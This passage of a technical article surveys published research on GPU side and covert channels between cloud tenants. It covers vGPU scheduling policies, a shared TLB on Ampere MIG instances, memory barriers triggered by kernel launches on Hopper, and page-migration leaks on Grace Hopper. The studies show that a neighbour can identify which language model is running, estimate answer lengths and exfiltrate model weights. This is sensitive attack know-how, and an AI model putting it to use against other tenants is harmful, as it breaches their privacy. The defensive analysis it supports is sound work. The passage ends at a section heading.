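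### Scheduling policies as a defence

A provider can choose how vGPUs take turns. NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs* describes three policies, which differ mainly in what happens to a VM's unused time.

**Best effort** is the default scheduling policy. If a VM has no work or finishes early, the scheduler moves on to the next one. A busy VM can therefore get far more than its normal share. Jin and colleagues concluded from their measurements that both Azure and Vultr used this policy.

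**Equal share** divides the GPU's time evenly among the VMs that are switched on. According to NVIDIA's *vGPU Features*, the GPU sits idle if a VM has no work during its turn.

**Fixed share** gives each VM a constant portion of GPU time that depends on the size of its vGPU. An 8 GB vGPU on an A10 gets a third of the time, even if the other two VMs are switched off.

NVIDIA presents the last two as ways to make performance predictable, not as security measures. Its *Scheduling Policies* warns that best effort guarantees no VM a minimum amount of GPU time. But if a turn lasts the same time whether a VM is busy or idle, its length should reveal almost nothing about the VM's work. Kim and colleagues propose equal turns as a defence for this reason, though they don't test it. Jin and colleagues measured turn lengths on their A10 under all three policies and found that they fluctuated noticeably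 under best effort and hardly changed under the other two.

Small differences in the length of turns may matter to a determined attacker. The scheduler can't always stop a program at exactly the right moment, so some turns run slightly over, and it shortens later turns to compensate. In a sample log in NVIDIA's guide, where three VMs have equal shares, the turns range from 2.078 to 2.086 milliseconds. The timer that Kim and colleagues used can distinguish half a microsecond, so these differences are large enough to measure. Nobody appears to have studied whether they depend on what the victim is running.

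Under equal share, a tenant could also count its neighbours and see when they come and go, because the time between its turns depends on how many other VMs are switched on. With turns of about 2.1 milliseconds, a tenant with two neighbours waits about 4.2 milliseconds, and the wait falls to 2.1 when one of them shuts down. Fixed share should prevent this, because the scheduler leaves an absent VM's portion unused.

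Neither policy clears the victim's entries from the TLB when its turn ends, and a turn of two milliseconds gives the spy about twenty times as long as it needs to read them. Regular turns might even help the spy by letting it take readings at even intervals. An idle VM would also displace fewer entries than a busy one, so the spy could use the TLB to detect activity that a fixed schedule hides. These are predictions from how the attack works, because Jin and colleagues ran their attacks only under best-effort scheduling.

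| What a neighbour could learn | Best effort | Equal share | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the victim's work lasts in each turn | Yes | Very little, if anything | Very little, if anything |
| Whether another VM is switched on | Often, if the VM is busy | Yes | Probably not |
| How the victim uses memory, from the TLB | Yes, as shown on an A10 | Probably | Probably |

Liu and colleagues suggested the milder change of capping the share that any one VM can take. This would make demanding programs look more alike, but a VM that used less than its limit would still visibly finish early.

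The fixed policies also don't cover every part of the GPU. NVIDIA's guide lists equal and fixed share only for the graphics engine, which also runs computing work, and lists only best effort for other engine types. A provider that chose fixed share would therefore still have no fixed schedule for the engines that copy data or decode video. If the clinic's program copied data for longer than usual, a neighbour's copies might have to wait, and the neighbour could measure that delay even if the graphics engine's schedule revealed nothing. No published experiment appears to have tested this between VMs.

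## Tenants in separate partitions of one GPU

NVIDIA recommended MIG in its reply to Kim and colleagues. MIG prevents their attack because tenants in separate instances never wait for each other's turns. If the clinic moved its language model into a MIG instance, an attacker in another instance would have to find something that the partitioning left shared.

Two research teams found gaps in the isolation between instances. On Ampere cards, all the instances share a translation lookaside buffer (TLB). On Hopper cards, launching a GPU kernel in one instance very slightly slows memory reads in the others.

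### What NVIDIA says MIG separates

According to NVIDIA's MIG user guide, the processors in each instance have "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". The guide lists the crossbar ports, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and DRAM address buses, but not the TLBs.

Giving each instance its own cache banks stops one tenant's data from displacing another's. But the guide doesn't mention requests that the cache handles without storing data, so it is unclear whether dividing the cache separates those too.

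On its product page, NVIDIA goes further and describes MIG on Hopper and Blackwell as "securely isolating each instance with confidential computing". Neither team tested that combination. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists only whole-GPU passthrough among the confidential modes NVIDIA then supported.

### The shared TLB on Ampere cards

Zhang and colleagues first mapped the TLBs of an A30 and an A100 with MIG switched off. On both cards, each pair of SMs has a small first-level TLB, each larger group of SMs has a second-level one, and a third-level TLB serves the whole chip.

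The researchers could not rely on timing alone to work out this structure, because a read takes about the same time whether its translation comes from the first level or the second. Instead, they loaded a known translation into the TLB, read from many other addresses, and then changed the translation in the GPU's memory without updating the TLB. When the program used the original address again, it reached the old location if the TLB still held the entry, and the new one if the other reads had pushed the entry out. Working out the structure this way required full control of the machine, but the later attacks needed no special privileges.

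When the measurements were repeated inside a MIG instance, the third-level TLB had the same size and layout as before. It would have been smaller if MIG had divided it between instances. Further tests confirmed that a program in one instance could displace TLB entries belonging to a program in another.

Ordinary programs rarely use the third level. The second-level TLB has 2,048 entries. As on the A10, each covers 16 pages of 2 MB, so together they can cover

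$$2{,}048 \times 16 \times 2\ \text{MB} = 64\ \text{GB}$$

of memory. No MIG instance on these cards has more than 40 GB, so once a program has touched all of its data, the second level can hold every translation it needs. This makes the third-level TLB a very quiet place for two cooperating programs to communicate, but it also means that a spy there will usually have little to see.

### Sending data through the TLB

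On these cards the third-level TLB has two halves, each with a small buffer for recently displaced entries. In the researchers' covert channel, the sender disturbed one buffer to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The receiver, in a different instance, repeatedly timed reads that depended on each buffer. A read took less than 850 clock cycles when its translation was still in a TLB and more than 1,250 when it wasn't.

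Zhang and colleagues first tried this on their own A30, split into two instances. They then opened several accounts with Puzl Cloud, a commercial provider, and got three tenants onto the same A100. Two tenants, each with a quarter of the card, acted as sender and receiver, while the third had the other half.

| Setting | Rate | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Own A30, no other work | 31.47 kbit/s | 0.21% |
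| Puzl Cloud A100, no other work | 31.36 kbit/s | 0.23% |
| Puzl Cloud, third tenant trains an image model | 31.30 kbit/s | 0.22% |
| Puzl Cloud, sender's own instance also trains one | 25.42 kbit/s | 0.47% |

Training in the third tenant's instance made no real difference to the channel, as expected from the size of the second-level TLB. Training in the sender's instance slowed the channel because the sender and the training program had to take turns there.

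This channel sends about 31,000 bits per second with 99.8% accuracy. It is more than four times as fast as the PCIe channel in *Veiled Pathways* and could carry a gigabyte of model weights in about three days. The receiver's main error was miscounting long runs of the same bit, so that some bits were lost or repeated. The usual capacity formula doesn't quite fit, because it is for errors that flip bits. Adding a short pause after each bit solved the miscounting but slowed the channel. On Puzl Cloud, with no other work running, this slower version sent about 17,500 bits per second without an error.

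The cloud test makes this stronger evidence than most of the experiments in this field, which ran only on the researchers' own machines. The attack still requires malicious code in the victim's instance. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning framework altered to steal trained models. If the clinic installed such a framework, it could leak the model's weights to another tenant on the same card even with its network access blocked.

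### What a spy learns from the shared TLB

The researchers also tried a side channel, which they describe as preliminary. The victim started training an image-recognition model in one instance of an A30, using one of six machine-learning frameworks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. From the other instance, the spy used Prime+Probe on the third-level TLB for the first 30 seconds. With 100 recordings of each framework, a classifier identified the framework correctly every time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. It was also right every time, without retraining, when the victim switched to another model or set of images.

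The published test identified the victim's software framework, not its neural network, although Gu and colleagues later summarised this work as identifying the network while it loads. PyTorch's pattern hardly changed when the researchers gave it a different model, which suggests it would be a poor way to tell PyTorch models apart.

The attack works only during start-up, when the program is using most of its memory for the first time, so its translations aren't yet in the second-level TLB. A stranger could notice that the clinic had restarted its server and perhaps learn which framework it used, but would see almost nothing while the model answered questions. Zhang and colleagues add that many customers use their provider's ready-made container images, so knowing the framework may reveal which image a tenant chose.

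A tenant can also use the shared TLB to slow a neighbour down. One test program read small pieces of data scattered across a very wide range of addresses, which forced it to use the third-level TLB. The program took 6.34 seconds normally and 8.11 seconds while a program in another instance kept clearing that TLB, an increase of 28%. Like the PCIe delays, this is an exception to NVIDIA's promise about performance, though few programs use memory this way.

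### NVIDIA's response and a software defence

Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA told them it had opened a ticket for its developers. The team had heard nothing more when they published in November 2023.

Dividing the TLB in hardware would be the most direct solution, but it wouldn't help people with existing cards. The researchers therefore built a program that monitors the third-level TLB from a spare instance. Normal work rarely uses that TLB, so heavy use suggests an attack, and the program then fills the buffers with noise. This disrupted the covert channel. A training job elsewhere on the card took about 79 minutes with or without the defence running.

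The main cost is the spare instance, which the provider can no longer rent out. The constant monitoring also uses extra power.

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) states that the H100 mitigates TLB side channels. The white paper is about the card's confidential computing modes, so it isn't clear whether the statement also covers ordinary MIG. Gu and colleagues report no TLB test of their own on Hopper.

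### How a kernel launch disturbs another instance

Gu and colleagues found a signal in GPU kernel launches, which a clinic's model can't avoid. A clinic whose model fits inside its instance may therefore be exposed even if Hopper has no shared TLB to exploit and the model moves too little data for PCIe contention to reveal much.

The signal comes from memory barriers. A GPU may reorder a program's reads and writes to save time. But if one thread writes a result and then sets a flag to show that it is ready, another thread must not see the flag before the result. A memory barrier between the two writes makes the GPU complete the first before it starts the second. The programmer can choose whether a barrier applies to a small group of threads, the whole GPU or the whole system, including the CPU.

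The researchers discovered the effect with NVIDIA's profiler, which reads performance counters. In one instance of an H100, they ran a program that only counted, and the profiler recorded about 2,000 L2 cache requests. When a program in another instance launched kernels continuously, the figure for the counting program rose to about 43,000. Nearly all the additional requests were memory barriers that the counting program hadn't issued.

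Copying, clearing or freeing GPU memory in the other instance had the same effect as launching a kernel, as did starting or ending a GPU program. All of these activities involve the driver. Ordinary reads and writes had no such effect. The researchers then had the other program issue barriers directly. The profiler's figures showed barriers for the whole GPU or the whole system, but not those for a small group of threads.

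They concluded that the driver very likely issues barriers as part of each launch, and that the hardware then acts on them in every instance's part of the L2 cache. This explanation fits all their measurements, but NVIDIA hasn't publicly described the mechanism.

The number of barriers depended on the time between kernel launches, not on the size of the kernel. A spy can therefore observe the timing of the victim's launches, but this doesn't directly reveal what each kernel calculates.

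### Detecting a delay of less than one per cent

A tenant normally can't use the profiler to spy on others, because the profiler requires extra privileges. But barriers also delay some memory reads in other instances, and any tenant can time its own reads.

When kernels launched continuously in a neighbouring partition, the observer's ordinary reads took 0.6% longer on average. This slowdown was hard to use as a signal because individual measurements varied so much that those taken with and without the neighbour's activity overlapped. It also appeared only when the observer had around a thousand or more reads in progress at once.

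Another type of read instruction gave a much clearer signal. NVIDIA doesn't document exactly what it does, but the researchers believe it enforces a stricter order on memory operations. The average delay was almost the same, at 0.7%, or about 11 clock cycles on a read that takes nearly 1,600. The TLB channel on Ampere cards had a gap of at least 400 cycles, but here the measurements were so steady that 11 cycles were enough to separate the two groups clearly.

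Gu and colleagues also tested whether NVIDIA's partitioning of the L2 cache stops one instance from displacing another's data. A program filled its own L2 partition and then checked for missing data while another instance read and wrote memory, launched kernels and made various driver calls. The partitioning held in 1,000 repetitions of each activity, with one exception. Whenever a program in any instance closed its connection to the GPU, the card emptied the whole L2 cache, including other instances' partitions. Programs usually do this only when they finish, so the researchers consider it difficult to exploit. Ordinary cache attacks such as Prime+Probe therefore don't work on the L2 cache between MIG instances. The partitioning doesn't stop the barrier attack, because that attack doesn't need to displace any data.

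### What launch timing reveals about a language model

The barriers can carry up to 1.57 kilobits per second as a covert channel on the H100, about a twentieth of the rate through the TLB. The sender launches kernels to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0. Because language models also launch kernels constantly, the researchers could use the same signal to observe a victim who wasn't cooperating.

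The victim ran one of 20 public language models with varying prompts. To identify the model, the spy took a measurement every 0.2 milliseconds for three seconds, long enough for any of the models to complete an answer. That is 5,000 measurements a second, about 15 times the rate in Jin and colleagues' TLB attack. The researchers made 300 recordings of each model, and their classifier achieved an average F1 score of 94.28%.

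They used the same method on several other kinds of work:

| What the spy had to identify | Possible answers | F1 score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 20 | 94.28% | About 5% |
| Prompt given to a mixture-of-experts model | 20 | 99% | About 5% |
| Social network that a program was searching | 5 | 98.4% | About 20% |
| Light or heavy traffic in a photograph | 2 | 83% | About 50% |

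The test with the mixture-of-experts model comes closest to revealing what somebody wrote. All 20 prompts contained the same number of tokens, so the classifier couldn't rely on length. The prompts used the model's experts differently, which changed the timing of the launches. The researchers had chosen the prompts for that reason, and the classifier had seen all 20 before, so the test doesn't show that a spy could reconstruct an unfamiliar prompt.

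The launch pattern also reveals how long an answer is. A language model first processes the whole prompt, which is called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Each kernel has more to do during prefill, so launches are further apart and the signal is weaker than during generation. The spy can therefore see when prefill ends and generation begins.

For GPT-Neo 1.3B, the researchers worked out the number of tokens in an answer from the length of the second phase, and were exactly right 97.4% of the time for answers of 30 to 100 tokens. Answers of 30 to 32 tokens took roughly 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, so each token added nearly 60 milliseconds. The spy took about 300 measurements in that time, which helps explain how it could count individual tokens.

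Prompt length was harder to estimate, because the model processes all the words of a prompt together, so a slightly longer prompt adds little time. For the same model, the spy could estimate prompt length to within about 15 tokens, or 11 English words, with more than 90% accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B processed prompts so quickly that the researchers found it very difficult to estimate their length.

The lengths of the prompt and the answer can suggest what a person is doing. A long prompt with a short answer might be a request for a summary, and a short prompt with a long answer might be a request to write something. Gu and colleagues take this idea from earlier research and didn't test how often such guesses would be right. If the clinic used its model both to summarise patients' records and to draft letters, a stranger might be able to tell which task it was doing without learning anything about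 a particular patient.

### How busy servers and other tenants affect the attack

The length attack depends on the model handling one request at a time. If it processes several together, the spy can see answers finishing at different moments but can't reliably match each length to a prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that people who rent a slice of a GPU are likely to have light traffic and so handle requests one at a time. That is plausible for a small clinic with a few users, but less so for a busy public service.

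The length attack also needs the model to run at a steady speed. In an answer of 60 tokens, each token accounts for less than 2% of the time, so a slowdown of 2% could make the answer look one token longer. Throttling caused by busy neighbours could slow the model that much. In the published test, only the spy and the victim were using the card.

The model-identification attack is limited to its list of 20 small models, each with at most about three billion parameters. A larger model would probably spend longer on each kernel and launch fewer per second, weakening the signal. The researchers found that the attack also works on an H200, but they don't report whether a classifier trained on one card can recognise models running on another.

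Other tenants add noise too, because the spy can't tell whose barriers caused a delay. To measure this, the researchers repeated the covert channel test with one or two other programs launching kernels at a fixed rate:

| Launches per second by each program | Capacity with one other program | Capacity with two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 kbit/s | 0.93 kbit/s |
| 2,000 | 1.05 kbit/s | 0.87 kbit/s |
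| 3,000 | 0.97 kbit/s | 0.77 kbit/s |

Even in the worst case, the channel kept about half its capacity. But real neighbours could be noisier than these programs. GPT-Neo, for example, would make more than 6,000 launches a second if its 19,000 or so launches all fell within a three-second recording. The researchers tested only the covert channel with a third tenant on the card, so the 94.28% and 97.4% figures for identifying models and counting tokens apply only to a card with two tenants.

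### Differences between cards and the vendors' replies

Spying through barriers depends on the generation of GPU, because kernel launches on Ampere cards don't trigger them:

| Effect between MIG instances | A30 and A100 (Ampere) | H100 and H200 (Hopper) |
|---|---|---|
| Instances share the last-level TLB | Yes | NVIDIA says it has mitigated the side channel |
| Barriers delay a neighbour's reads | Yes | Yes |
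| Kernel launches trigger these barriers | No | Yes |
| Copying or freeing memory triggers them | Yes | Yes |

The last row leaves some risk for Ampere users. A program too large for its instance may constantly copy data in and out of GPU memory, and those copies would trigger barriers. Gu and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't build an attack from it.

Updating the driver is unlikely to help, at least with the versions available so far. The researchers got the same results with several versions, from August 2024 to July 2025.

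Gu and colleagues told NVIDIA about the attack on 30 June 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report on 25 July and asked them to keep it private for three months, then lifted that restriction on 13 October. They presented the paper at a security conference in August 2026. NVIDIA gave them no details of any plan to fix Hopper cards, but said that Blackwell has stronger isolation between MIG instances, which makes the signal harder to distinguish from noise. That would weaken the attack but might not stop it, and the researchers don't report any tests on Blackwell.

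They also contacted AMD, which investigated the attack on its own GPUs and said it would publish a security brief advising customers to follow established practices against side channels. The paper doesn't say whether AMD found the same leak.

### Hiding the launches

Gu and colleagues suggest two defences that tenants could use themselves. They don't report testing either.

The clinic could add noise by renting a second instance on the same card and running a program there that issues barriers at random times. The noise would have to be strong, since two programs each launching 3,000 kernels a second only halved the covert channel's capacity. Issuing barriers directly is more disruptive than launching kernels, so it might be enough to hide the clinic's activity. It would also slow other tenants' work slightly, because it can slow ordinary reads in other instances by up to 3.2%.

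The clinic could instead avoid renting a second instance by putting the extra barriers in its own program. However, barriers slow reads and writes much more in the instance that issues them than in the others, so the model could become considerably slower.

The other defence is to merge many short kernels into a few long ones. This would give the spy fewer launches to observe, and some programmers already do it to make their software faster. Merging takes a lot of work, especially when a program relies on closed libraries such as cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks, which uses many short kernels. It might also leave the length of an answer exposed. If the model still launched at least one kernel for every token, a spy who could detect single launches could count them.

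### Separate instances or separate virtual machines

In both studies the attacker and the victim were in separate MIG instances, but neither paper says they were in separate virtual machines. Gu and colleagues assume two ordinary users on one system, and ran all their tests on their own computers. Zhang and colleagues used the instances directly in their laboratory. They list Puzl Cloud as based on Kubernetes, software for managing containers, and don't mention a hypervisor between its tenants.

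The experiments therefore show that information crosses a MIG boundary, but not that it crosses a hypervisor. Many providers rent out virtual machines, and one that uses MIG-backed vGPUs could reasonably say that nobody has tested these attacks on its setup.

However, a hypervisor might not make much difference. It can withhold sensor readings, but it doesn't handle every memory read by a GPU program. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) shows how NVIDIA pairs MIG instances with virtual machines. The driver in each VM controls its instance through a "virtual function", a feature that makes one PCIe device look like several. TLB lookups and memory barriers happen inside the GPU, where the hypervisor has no obvious way to intervene. Jin and colleagues' attack supports this view because it used TLB entries left by another VM, although those VMs took turns on an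 undivided GPU.

The barrier attack is less certain to work between VMs, because it depends on what the driver does at each launch. The driver inside a VM might issue fewer barriers, or the software that manages the vGPUs might add its own. One test would be to give two VMs an instance each on the same H100 and measure whether kernel launches in one still slow down reads in the other.

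## Page faults and page migration between partitions

If the clinic's model outgrows its MIG instance, some of its data has to stay in the CPU's memory, and the GPU has to fetch it. This can easily happen with language models, which keep intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache. Long conversations or many simultaneous users can make the cache larger than the GPU's memory. Fetching the data involves hardware and software that MIG doesn't divide. On NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chip, a tenant can learn about its neighbours by checking whether its own data moves and how quickly.

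### How a GPU uses the CPU's memory

Computers manage memory in fixed-size blocks called pages. NVIDIA's Unified Virtual Memory (UVM) lets a program use one set of addresses for both CPU and GPU memory, and moves pages between the two automatically. When the GPU needs a page that isn't available to it, a page fault occurs. The GPU records the fault in a buffer and interrupts the CPU. The driver then reads the buffer, updates its records of where the page is, and has a copy engine move the page to the GPU. The part of the program that needed the page has to wait until this is done and the GPU repeats the failed instruction.

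Grace Hopper, or GH200, avoids most of these faults. It combines a 72-core Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module, joined by a fast link called NVLink-C2C. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly over this link without moving the page first. But the GPU's own memory is faster, so pages that the GPU uses often are worth moving. The GPU finds them with access counters, which track how often it uses each region of the CPU's memory. By default, the GPU notifies the driver after 256 accesses, and the driver moves the page while the program keeps running.

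*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that page migration leaks information between MIG instances through the pool of access counters and the driver that moves pages, both of which the instances share. A spy can tell whether its page has moved by timing a read, so it doesn't need telemetry or performance counters.

### A shared pool of counters

The GPU has 256 access counters, in eight sets of 32. Each counter covers 2 MB of physical memory, so together they can track 512 MB at a time. When a program uses a region that has no counter, the GPU takes one from another region in the same set, and that region's count is lost. It takes the counter with the lowest count if that count is below seven, and otherwise the least recently used one.

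One experiment ran two programs to test whether MIG divides this pool. The first read one of its pages 254 times, two short of the threshold, and stopped. The second then read some of its own pages before the first made its last two reads. If the second had read only a few pages, the first program's page moved as expected. If it had read about 360 to 380 pages, the first program's page usually stayed where it was because its count had been lost. The figure is higher than 256 because neighbouring pages can share a counter. The result was the same on an undivided GPU and in separate MIG instances.

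Working out the exact layout of the counters required a modified driver, which a tenant couldn't install on a shared host. The attacks themselves needed only ordinary privileges.

In the covert channel, the receiver brings one of its pages close to the threshold and waits. The sender uses enough pages to take over the receiver's counter if it wants to send a 1, and does nothing if it wants to send a 0. The receiver then makes its last few reads and checks whether the page has moved, which indicates a 0.

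| Covert channel | Raw rate | Error rate | Capacity after errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters, one set | 8,500 bits/s | 1.5% | About 7,500 bits/s |
| Counters, two sets | 15,500 bits/s | About 5% | About 11,000 bits/s |
| Driver delay | 8,100 bits/s | 4% | About 6,100 bits/s, when it works |

The capacities are approximate because the error rates include lost and extra bits as well as flipped ones. Using two sets didn't quite double the transmission rate, because the additional page moves competed for the driver's time.

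The counter channel is slower than the TLB channel on Ampere cards, but more than five times as fast as the channel Gu and colleagues built from memory barriers.

The counters work as a side channel only if the victim's GPU program uses the CPU's memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested ten small programs from a benchmark suite, and had to change how the programs reserved memory to make them affect the counters. A spy in another instance then identified the program with an F1 score of 94.5%, compared with about 10% for random guessing. The counters should reveal very little about the clinic's model if it fits in GPU memory and reserves that memory in the usual way. The researchers didn't try to identify language models this way.

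A more precise attack may be possible, because an access count can remain after the program that produced it exits. In one test, a program read a page 128 times and exited. When it started again and read the same page another 128 times, the page moved if another program had kept the GPU in use. The driver clears the counters only when a program starts on an otherwise idle GPU, which may rarely happen on a busy shared card.

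The pages on this system are 64 KB, so up to 32 can share one counter. If a spy and a victim each had one of those pages, the spy could raise the count close to 256, let the victim run, and then count how many more reads it took to reach 256. Nazaraliyev and colleagues estimate that this could reveal the victim's number of accesses to within 5%, but they present it as a future attack. The spy would need a page right beside the victim's in physical memory, which is hard to arrange because ordinary programs can't see physical addresses.

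### Delays in the shared driver

The second signal is a delay in moving the spy's page, which a victim can cause by keeping the driver busy, even without using the CPU's memory from the GPU. When a counter reaches its threshold, the driver has to read the notification, decide where the page should go and start the copy, one step after another. The driver uses the same queue to handle page faults. Other common operations, such as reserving or freeing memory, can hold locks that the driver needs before it can move a page.

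On an otherwise idle machine, the page usually moves after the spy has read it another 20 to 30 times past the threshold. If the spy can read it more times than that, the driver was probably busy. The spy can take up to about 17,000 of these measurements a second, compared with 5,000 in the memory-barrier attack.

In the covert channel based on this delay, the sender asks for its own pages to move, which makes the receiver wait longer. The channel delivered its message in only about half of the runs, because the sender couldn't control how busy the driver became. The rate of 8,100 bits per second applies to successful runs, and a sender would need some way to detect failures and retry.

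The same delay allowed a spy to recognise several kinds of program. For each test in this table, the researchers made 100 recordings of each program or model, and trained and tested several classifiers on them:

| What the spy had to identify | Possible answers | Best F1 score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's sample GPU programs | 25 | 93.6% | About 4% |
| Language models | 20 | 93.7% | About 5% |
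| CPU benchmark programs | 25 | 89.0% | About 4% |

The CPU result is surprising because those victims don't use the GPU. The researchers attribute it to a lock in Linux. Before moving a page, the driver has to read the memory map of the program that owns it, and may have to wait if that program is changing the map.

But each program has its own memory map and lock, so the explanation accounts only for how a program could delay its own pages, not another program's. The spy and the victim also shared a CPU and an operating system, and competition for those may be part of the cause. If so, better isolation inside the GPU wouldn't stop this leak.

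The language models were all small, with at most about three billion parameters. The example traces show distinctive patterns as each model's program starts up on the GPU, so the classifier may have relied heavily on these. If so, it would be much less useful against the clinic if the clinic's server loads the model once and then runs for weeks. The researchers don't report how accurately a spy could identify a model that was already loaded.

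Spying this way also uses a lot of memory. A page that has moved to the GPU can't provide another measurement until it moves back, so the spy uses a new page each time. At 64 KB a page, the 737,000 measurements in one 45-second recording of a CPU program would move more than 45 GB to the GPU. Each recording of a language model had only about 120,000 measurements, which would move a little under 8 GB. A spy with a small MIG instance might have to keep freeing pages or moving them back to watch for much longer.

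### Using a classifier on another provider's machine

An attacker usually can't train a classifier on labelled recordings of the victim, so they have to train it on another machine and rely on the same patterns appearing on the victim's. Most of the fingerprinting studies described so far trained and tested their classifiers on the same machine, so their results don't show whether a classifier trained on one machine would work on another.

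Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested it with two GH200 machines. They trained a classifier on recordings from a machine at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested the classifier on recordings from a machine rented from Lambda, a commercial cloud provider. The machines ran different versions of NVIDIA's driver and CUDA. The researchers used 80 recordings of each of 20 language models for training and 20 of each for testing.

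The classifier identified the correct model 72% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing, and made about 112 mistakes in 400 recordings. That might be accurate enough for an attacker who only wanted a shortlist of likely models, but an attacker planning to spend a lot of money on an attack tailored to one model would want more evidence.

The drop from 94% to 72% can't be attributed to the change of machines alone, because the second test also used a different type of classifier and a different description of the signal, based on the burst of activity while a model loads. The researchers don't report how well that classifier performed on new recordings from CloudLab, and it might have scored below 94% even there.

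A real attacker could do better or worse than 72%. They could rent a GH200 from the victim's provider and train on the same software versions, which would probably help. Recording the victim several times might also help, but not if the classifier mistakes the victim's model for the same wrong one each time.

However, the researchers adjusted the measurements separately for each machine to remove differences in normal behaviour. For the Lambda machine, they could use recordings of all 20 models. An attacker might have only a few recordings of one unknown model, and would need to find the machine's normal behaviour some other way, perhaps by renting a second instance and running known models there.

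### Estimating the length of an answer

The researchers also used the driver delay to estimate how many tokens a language model had processed. They gave 20 prompts to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, one at a time. The spy's recording showed the program starting, the model processing the prompt and writing its answer, and then a distinctive pattern as the program shut down. The shutdown pattern appeared later when the answer was longer. The researchers fitted a straight line to four fifths of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

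The estimates were off by 4.6 tokens on average, which is accurate enough to tell a short answer from a long one, since the prompts and answers together ranged from 23 to 146 tokens. The line explained 92% of the variation in length. If the test recordings had the same mix of lengths as the 20 prompts, that implies a root-mean-square error of roughly 14 tokens, so some estimates were probably off by much more than 4.6.

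The model was also slow, taking about a third of a second per additional output token, so the spy's error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to about 1.5 seconds. In Gu and colleagues' tests, GPT-Neo took nearly 60 milliseconds per token. If the spy's timing error stayed the same at that speed, it would equal about 25 tokens.

The method estimates the combined length of the prompt and answer, although the paper's abstract describes it as estimating the length of the prompt. The prompts contained only 8 to 18 tokens and the answers 9 to 128, so most of the variation came from the answers. The test therefore doesn't show that a spy could tell a short question from a long medical record.

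The reliance on shutdown is a bigger problem for an attacker. If the clinic starts a program for each request and closes it afterwards, the spy can see when the answer ends. But a normal server keeps the model loaded between requests, so the spy would need to detect the end of an answer from the driver's activity alone. The published test doesn't show how accurate that would be.

### NVIDIA's reply

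These attacks crossed the boundary between MIG instances, but not a hypervisor. Nazaraliyev and colleagues assume that each tenant has a container and a MIG instance, and that all the containers share the host's driver. They describe this as the strongest isolation available between tenants sharing a GH200, because NVIDIA doesn't support vGPUs on Arm systems. They ran both the spy and the victim themselves on both machines.

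If each VM ran its own driver, the VMs would not share the driver that the delay signal depends on. The counter attack might still work, because the counters, like the TLBs, are inside the GPU, but nobody has tested it between VMs. All the experiments used the GH200, so they don't show that an H100 connected by PCIe has the same leaks.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it doesn't consider them a security issue. It said that the leakage is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink.

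In most of the published results, a spy learned which of a known list of programs was running, or roughly how long an answer was, but not what anybody wrote. Such coarse information can still be valuable. Knowing which model is running helps an attacker choose prompts that are likely to exploit its weaknesses, and a specialised model may reveal what its owner does.

The researchers reject the second point because their attacks don't require the victim and the attacker to share NVLink. They found that most of the delay comes from steps in the driver. They add that tenants on systems with several GH200 modules could affect each other through the driver even without a shared link, but they report no experiment with more than one module.

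It isn't clear which links NVIDIA meant. NVLink also connects separate GPUs, and keeping untrusted tenants off those links would not stop an attack within one module. But if NVIDIA meant the link between the CPU and GPU, which all the MIG instances on a GH200 would normally use, its reply would imply that customers who don't trust each other shouldn't share a GH200 at all. That advice would be useful to providers, but it would conflict with NVIDIA's presentation of MIG as secure isolation.

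### Dividing the counters and the driver

Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each MIG instance its own set of access counters. There are enough for this, since the GPU has eight sets and at most seven instances. The hardware would have to change, because it currently chooses a counter set from the physical address of the data. The proposal could also make the GPU less efficient at finding busy pages, since one set of 32 counters can track only 64 MB at a time.

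Private counters wouldn't stop the delays in the driver, so the researchers suggest also isolating each instance's use of the driver, as MIG-backed vGPUs do on other systems. They warn that the delays might then move to the vGPU manager, which handles requests from all the VMs, but they didn't test this.

The paper doesn't discuss switching off counter-driven migration, which would stop both attacks in their published form because the spy has to make its own pages move. But this could slow programs that need the CPU's memory, and a spy might be able to use ordinary page faults instead, since the driver handles them in the same queue.

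Providers could also try to detect an attack. Existing detectors for GPU side channels rely on performance counters, but MIG divides the counters between instances, so a detector in one instance would probably miss a spy in another. The researchers suggest monitoring all the instances from the host.

### Page faults between separate vGPUs

*MIGraine* (2026), by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, appears to test page faults under stronger isolation. It describes attacks based on competition between page faults in different MIG instances. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, the leakage persists even when the instances are set up as separate vGPUs.

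NVIDIA assigns MIG-backed vGPUs to virtual machines. If the attacker and the victim were in separate VMs, the attack crossed a hypervisor as well as a MIG boundary, and giving each tenant its own driver would not be enough to stop page faults from leaking information. The contention would have to occur in something the tenants still share, such as the GPU's fault-handling hardware or the vGPU manager.

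Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe MIGraine in a single sentence, without giving the GPU model, the arrangement of the VMs, the accuracy or speed of the attacks, or NVIDIA's response. The sentence is good reason to doubt that a hypervisor closes every leak between MIG instances, but not enough to judge how serious this leak is. A provider would want to know whether the victim was an ordinary program or one written to cause unusually many page faults, since a model that fits in its instance's memory may cause very few.

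Even a clear result from MIGraine would apply only to page faults, and wouldn't settle whether the access-counter or memory-barrier attacks work between VMs.

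## Tenants with separate GPUs in one server

The clinic could avoid sharing caches, TLBs and access counters by renting a whole GPU through passthrough, but the stranger might rent another GPU in the same server. The two GPUs can share NVLink connections, parts of the PCIe bus and the memory attached to the CPUs. Researchers have found leaks in all three, though only the NVLink experiments included a test between virtual machines that each had their own GPUs.

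### Reaching another GPU's cache over NVLink

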